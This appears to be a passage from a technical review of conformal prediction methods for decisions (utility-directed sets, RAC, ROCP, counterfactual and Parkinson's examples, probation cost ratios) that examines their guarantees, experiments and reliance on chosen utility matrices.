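Utility-directed conformal prediction keeps the ordinary coverage guarantee while seeking the prediction sets with the lowest average cost. For costs that add up across labels, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues offer the two scores from the chest-pain example: a label's probability divided by its listing penalty, and the APS score plus λ times a running total of penalties. The user chooses λ by trying several values on held-out data. The user then computes the threshold on fresh calibration cases, because reusing the data from the λ search would lose the coverage guarantee.

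A third score handles costs that depend on the combination of labels. A doctor can act more easily on a set of skin conditions if they all belong to one family, so the cost of a set might be the number of disease families it includes. The method builds the set one label at a time, each time adding the label with the best combination of high probability and low resulting cost. A label's score is the total probability of the set after that label is added, and calibration proceeds as usual.

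These scores can greatly reduce the penalty. On ImageNet, with a 90% target and random penalties between 0.25 and 1 for each label, the average total penalty was 150 for standard APS sets, 26 with the running total and 5.3 with the ratio. On photographs of 114 skin conditions, where the model's best guess was right only 37% of the time, the corresponding averages were 86, 73 and 61. When the penalty was the number of disease families in the set, the third score reduced it from 6.1 per set to 2.9. However, those sets listed 64 conditions on average, compared with 42 for the standard ones.

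In one case of squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the standard set had nine conditions, some malignant and some not. The new set had five, all malignant, which is clearly more useful. But, as with listing penalties, this cost does not discourage omitting the true diagnosis, and its preference for lists with few disease families could even encourage it. If a list has eight benign rashes and one melanoma, dropping the melanoma leaves one fewer family on the list and so lowers the cost.

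### Sets designed for the max-min rule

Kiyani and colleagues work with a matrix of actions and diagnoses. Their example for chest X-rays scores each combination from 0 to 10:

| Action | If normal | If pneumonia | If COVID-19 | If lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Additional testing | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

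Suppose the prediction set is {Normal, COVID-19}. Over these two labels, the lowest utility is 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics, 2 for quarantine and 4 for testing. The max-min rule therefore selects testing, and the doctor gets a utility of at least 4 whenever the set contains the true label. Kiyani and colleagues call this number a utility certificate. No other rule based only on the prediction sets has a better worst-case guarantee.

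A hospital might hope to do better by skipping the sets. It could search directly for the policy with the highest average promise, provided the promises hold with probability at least 1 − α. Kiyani and colleagues proved that this gains nothing over well-designed sets with the max-min rule. Take any policy that performs action a(x) for patient x and promises a utility of ν(x). Now form the set of labels under which the action delivers that much:

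C(x) = {y : u(a(x), y) ≥ ν(x)}.

This set contains the true label exactly when the promise holds, so its coverage is at least 1 − α. Applying the max-min rule to the set gives a promise of at least ν(x), because a(x) is one of the available actions. (If no label delivers the promised utility, the proof puts one suitable label in the set.) Conversely, applying the rule to any sets with valid coverage gives a valid promise for each patient. The best average promise is therefore the same either way.

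Sets built this way leave out the labels under which the action turns out worst. If the action is to do nothing and the promise is 10, the set is {Normal}. It omits pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity because doing nothing turns out badly under all three. A doctor who read this set as an ordinary differential diagnosis could therefore be badly misled.

The practical algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), approximates the best sets from a model's probabilities.

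1. For a patient x and a coverage level t, find the highest utility that each action reaches with probability at least t, according to the model. The best of these is the promise θ(x, t).
2. Put a price β on coverage and give each patient the level t that maximises θ(x, t) + βt. The patient's set contains every label under which the chosen action delivers the promise.
3. For each candidate label y of a new patient, treat y as true and find the smallest β at which at least a share 1 − α of the n + 1 sets contain their labels.
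4. Include y in the final set if the new patient's set at that β contains it. Then apply the max-min rule to the final set.

For the true label, β depends on all n + 1 patients in the same way, so the usual exchangeability argument gives coverage of at least 1 − α. Inaccurate probabilities lower the promised utility but don't break the coverage guarantee.

The role of the price is easiest to see in a patient who is either healthy or, with a small probability d, has COVID-19. Doing nothing promises 10 and keeps the promise with probability 1 − d. Testing promises only 4 but always delivers it. Doing nothing therefore wins if 10 + β(1 − d) is larger than 4 + β, which means

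d < 6/β.

When β is 60, the doctor would ignore any probability of COVID-19 below 6/60, or 10%. The 6 is the utility a healthy patient loses from a needless test, while β comes from α and the calibration data. The cutoff doesn't include the harm of leaving COVID-19 untreated.

### RAC on chest X-rays

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on a public collection of chest X-rays with these four labels. They compared it with the max-min rule applied to other conformal sets, and with a method that uses no sets, which calibrates the model's probabilities and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. The promised utility was higher with RAC than with the other conformal sets at every α, and the average utility was also higher.

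Acting on the probabilities had the highest average utility, but it chose no action for more than 60% of patients with COVID-19. With α at 0.02, RAC reduced this share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. The pattern was similar for film recommendations, where recommending a film that the user would rate y stars has a utility of y − 3. With α at 0.05, RAC recommended 75% fewer of the films that users rated one or two stars, and its average utility was 15% lower.

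Much of the problem behind the 60% figure probably lies in the utility matrix, so the figure is a weaker argument against trusting probabilities than it looks. In the matrix, testing a healthy person loses 6 points and failing to test someone with COVID-19 loses 8. With those numbers, doing nothing has the higher expected utility until the probability of COVID-19 reaches 6/(6 + 8), or 43%, and few doctors would require a probability that high before testing.

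If this utility matrix reflected a hospital's values, taking no action for those patients would often be the right decision given the information available to the model, and RAC would slightly lower average utility. A hospital that finds this result unacceptable has values that differ from the matrix, and it could correct the entry for missed COVID-19 before trying a different method.

### When severe errors cost ten times more

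Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment with each utility converted to a loss (10 minus the utility), and again with the tenfold losses from the earlier X-ray example. Under the tenfold losses, doing nothing for a patient with COVID-19 has a loss of 100, and testing a healthy patient has a loss of 6. Someone who minimises expected loss would then order tests once the probability of COVID-19 reaches about 6%, instead of 43%.

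Their method, Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (ROCP), follows the same steps as RAC but aims at the mean loss. It picks the action with the lowest worst expected loss, using the earlier formula that also counts losses outside the set. Those outside losses affect the design of the sets too. Where RAC looks only at the level that an action's loss stays below with probability t, ROCP scores the action by

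t × (that level) + (1 − t) × (the action's worst possible loss).

With the original losses, ROCP and RAC gave similar results. ROCP had a slightly higher average loss but made fewer critical mistakes, meaning cases in which a sick patient got the worst possible action. In this matrix, that action is always to do nothing.

With the tenfold losses, RAC's average loss rose sharply as α grew, and it made about as many critical mistakes as before. This is because making untreated COVID-19 ten times worse doesn't change RAC's cutoff of 6/β. A larger α lowers β, which raises the cutoff, so more sick patients fall below it at a loss of 100 each. ROCP's average loss stayed stable, and it made almost no critical mistakes.

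For larger values of α, this success follows from arithmetic alone. In the earlier example with the set {Normal}, ROCP's rule switched from no action to testing at an α of 0.06. Every other set makes no action look even worse, so above that level ROCP always chooses testing or treatment, whatever the X-ray looks like. That rules out critical mistakes, but every healthy patient also gets tests or treatment.

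A hospital could get some of the benefit while keeping ordinary conformal sets. When Wang and Dobriban used ROCP's action rule with such sets instead of the max-min rule, losses fell at every α from 0.05 upwards. They also built a toy driving task from street photographs, labelled by whether there is a hazard close ahead, to the left or to the right. On this task, RAC's average loss began to rise once α passed about 0.03, while ROCP's remained stable.

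### Whether the sets are still needed

Acting on calibrated probabilities gave about the same average loss as ROCP under the tenfold matrix, and the lowest average loss under the original matrix. It also gave the highest average utility in both of RAC's experiments. On the X-rays and the films, the sets would not have helped a decision maker who cared about the average. On the driving task, however, ROCP matched or beat every alternative, perhaps because the probabilities came from a general-purpose object detector.

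This fits the earlier point that good probabilities are more useful to such a decision maker than a set is. RAC and ROCP need those probabilities anyway to design their sets.

The remaining argument for prediction sets is that they might protect against bad probabilities. These experiments calibrated on data from the same collection as the test cases, which favours the method that relies on probabilities. At a new hospital, the probabilities might be much worse. But the coverage guarantee assumes that the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, so it could fail there too.

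Utility-directed conformal prediction, RAC and ROCP guarantee only marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases. RAC's lower bounds on utility could therefore be wrong for every patient with a rare lethal condition. Kiyani and colleagues leave separate guarantees for each true label to future work, and Wang and Dobriban suggest them as an extension.

A hospital that has a cost matrix and well-tested probabilities should probably start by minimising expected loss. RAC makes more sense for someone who needs a guarantee that holds a stated share of the time, and ROCP for someone who distrusts the probabilities and can afford extra tests.

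### Actions that change the outcome

Whether an X-ray shows pneumonia doesn't depend on what the doctor decides, but some decisions affect the outcome being predicted. If a doctor is choosing between a drug and surgery, and the label is the patient's condition a year later, each treatment has its own possible label, and the doctor will see only the one for the treatment chosen.

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) extends RAC to such cases by giving each patient a separate prediction set for every action. The max-min rule then compares the worst outcome in the drug's set with the worst in the surgery's and picks the treatment with the better one.

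Even if each treatment's sets have 95% coverage, coverage can be lower for the treatments that patients actually receive. Suppose the drug's sets wrongly leave out a bad outcome for 5% of patients, and the surgery's sets do the same for a different 5%. Because the rule favors sets with no bad outcome, it tends to pick the drug for patients whose drug set is wrong and surgery for those whose surgery set is wrong. Coverage for the chosen treatments could then be only 90%. With ten treatments, it could be as low as 50%.

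Zheng and Jin instead require 95% coverage for the outcome of whichever action the rule selects, which they call policy-coupled coverage. This requirement is somewhat circular, because the sets determine the action, which in turn determines which set must contain its outcome. They proved that under this requirement, the max-min rule is again the best worst-case rule for a quantile goal, and that well-designed sets again do as well as searching over policies directly. In simulations and a real email-marketing experiment, their method kept valid coverage and achieved higher utility than existing approaches. But the goal is still a quantile, so the severity of the worst outcomes matters as little as it does in RAC.

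### Adding diagnoses to Parkinson's sets

*Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (Bi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a penalty matrix more modestly, to enlarge existing prediction sets. The study included 3,434 people in a Canadian research network. Of these, 83% had Parkinson's disease, 5% had related or other neurological conditions grouped as "atypical", and 12% were healthy. The typical record lacked about three quarters of its possible entries.

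They began with a separate threshold for each class, aiming for 95% coverage of the atypical group and 90% of the others. Because so much information was missing, they ran 21 versions of the analysis, with different models and assumptions about the gaps, and combined the scores. Their exploratory rule then considered adding labels to each set. A set's penalty has two parts:

- Length: 0 for one label, 0.5 for two and 1 for all three.
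- Omission: 0 if the set contains the true label. Otherwise, it is the cost of mistaking the true label for the least harmful label in the set. Calling a sick person healthy is among the errors with a higher cost.

The rule computes each set's expected penalty under each of the 21 versions and picks the set whose highest expected penalty is smallest. It also enlarges every set that contains only "healthy".

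| Method | Parkinson's coverage | Atypical coverage | Healthy coverage | Labels per set | Worst expected penalty | Part due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best label | 98.6% | 10.3% | 57.2% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Class-wise sets, main model | 93.1% | 98.1% | 93.3% | 1.85 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Class-wise sets, combined scores | 89.9% | 96.7% | 88.9% | 1.81 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Combined scores, then enlarged | 100% | 97.3% | 90.7% | 2.04 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

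(The last column follows from the average number of labels.)

Compared with the combined sets, enlargement cut the penalty for omissions from about 0.50 to 0.07 and added about a fifth of a label per set on average. The reduction is limited evidence of a benefit, because the rule picks sets to minimise this penalty, which comes from the models' predictions and not from measured harm.

Coverage for Parkinson's disease was 100% because every enlarged set contained it, which also meant that no set cleared anyone as healthy. Before enlargement, 445 of the 10,302 test records (three per person) had a set containing only "healthy", and in 24 of those the person was sick. Enlarging the sets prevented those 24 errors but also removed 421 correct all-clears. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong all-clear harms a patient, compared with the effect of further appointments on a healthy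 person.

Among the records with the most missing information, the enlarged sets included "healthy" for only 81% of the healthy people. Adding labels can't lower coverage, so the combined sets included it for at most 81% before the rule enlarged them, and the rule didn't add "healthy" often enough to correct the shortfall.

Under the study's penalties, reporting a single label scores better than reporting class-wise sets, even though it misses nine in ten atypical cases. This is because the length penalty applies to every record, while only 5% of records are atypical. Bi and colleagues say that they chose the penalties for the study and that the penalties are not evidence of clinical usefulness, a caution the single-label result supports.

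### Where the numbers come from

None of these methods produces the utilities. Someone has to supply them, and the published examples are not very reassuring.

Kiyani and colleagues made their X-ray matrix with ChatGPT, which also wrote a justification citing clinical guidelines. They call the matrix a proof of concept and say that real use would need one reflecting the interests of everyone involved. That is reasonable for testing an algorithm, but Wang and Dobriban built both of their X-ray matrices from the same numbers. The 60% figure and the comparison between RAC and ROCP therefore depend on numbers that no clinician is reported to have set.

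People with a stake in the decision can also choose the numbers. In *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*, Kuchibhotla and Berk (2021) studied forecasts for about 100,000 people on probation in a large city. The probation department used such forecasts to decide how closely to supervise each person, with options ranging from monthly check-ins at an electronic kiosk to home detention. The possible forecasts were an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for a nonviolent crime or no arrest.

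The target cost ratio was 5 to 1 for forecasting no arrest when the person was later arrested for a violent crime. It was 2 to 1 for forecasting a nonviolent arrest when the later arrest was for a violent crime, and for forecasting no arrest when the later arrest was for a nonviolent crime. Kuchibhotla and Berk say that stakeholders usually agree on such ratios quickly, but that other groups might choose different ones. They call these ratios illustrative in one place and specified by stakeholders in another, so it isn't clear whose values the ratios reflect.

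The cost ratios strongly affect the forecasts. On test data, the model forecast no arrest for 682 people who were later arrested for violence, and forecast violence for 3,753 people who weren't arrested at all. Of everyone with a forecast of violence, 69% were not arrested for a violent crime. Kuchibhotla and Berk attribute much of this to the high cost placed on missing violent offenders. A lower ratio would have spared many people intrusive supervision, but the model would have missed more of those later arrested for violence. People on probation might well prefer a lower ratio than their neighbours would.

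Officials also need to agree on what "5 to 1" means, or they could end up with a system built on a different meaning from the one they had in mind. Kuchibhotla and Berk check the ratio by counting errors, and 3,753 divided by 682 is 5.5, which is close to the target. In decision theory, a 5 to 1 cost ratio instead sets a probability threshold. If the choice is between forecasting violence and forecasting no arrest, the system forecasts violence whenever its probability is above 1/6. The resulting error counts could be in almost any ratio, depending on how well the model separates the two groups.

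### When the utilities are wrong

The coverage guarantee holds for any utility matrix, even a wrong one, because calibration in RAC and ROCP counts only how often the sets contain the true label. Checking coverage therefore can't reveal a bad matrix. RAC's utility guarantees would still hold as often as stated, but the utilities wouldn't reflect what happens to patients.

Using the wrong loss matrix can do much more harm in one direction than in the other. Suppose an X-ray leaves a 20% chance of COVID-19 and an 80% chance that the patient is healthy. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 2 under the original losses and 20 under the tenfold ones, while testing has an expected loss of 5.2 under both. A hospital that uses the original matrix when the tenfold one is right does nothing, and its expected loss is 14.8 higher than if it had tested. The opposite mistake leads it to order an unnecessary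 test, which raises its expected loss by only 3.2.

A hospital that is unsure which of the two sets of losses is right can average them, because expected loss is proportional to the losses. Testing is then better for this patient if the tenfold losses have more than about an 18% chance of being right. People who disagree strongly about the harm of a missed case might still agree on whether to test.

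A wrong matrix affects RAC differently. RAC makes the same choice between testing and doing nothing under both sets of losses, so a mistake about how bad untreated COVID-19 is would not change that choice. Someone who can't put a number on the worst outcomes might see this as an advantage, but it is also why RAC did badly when those outcomes became ten times worse.

For sets that already exist, the max-min rule needs only a ranking of every combination of action and diagnosis from best to worst. RAC needs numerical utilities to design its sets, because it averages the utilities it guarantees across patients. Kiyani and colleagues leave open how RAC performs when the utilities are wrong and whether a similar method could work from preferences alone.

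Until there is a better way to choose the utilities, a hospital can compute its decisions under several plausible matrices and see which patients are affected. If it minimizes expected loss, doing nothing is best under both X-ray matrices for patients whose chance of COVID-19 is below about 6%, and under neither for patients above 43%. Disagreement about how bad a missed case is therefore matters only for the patients in between.
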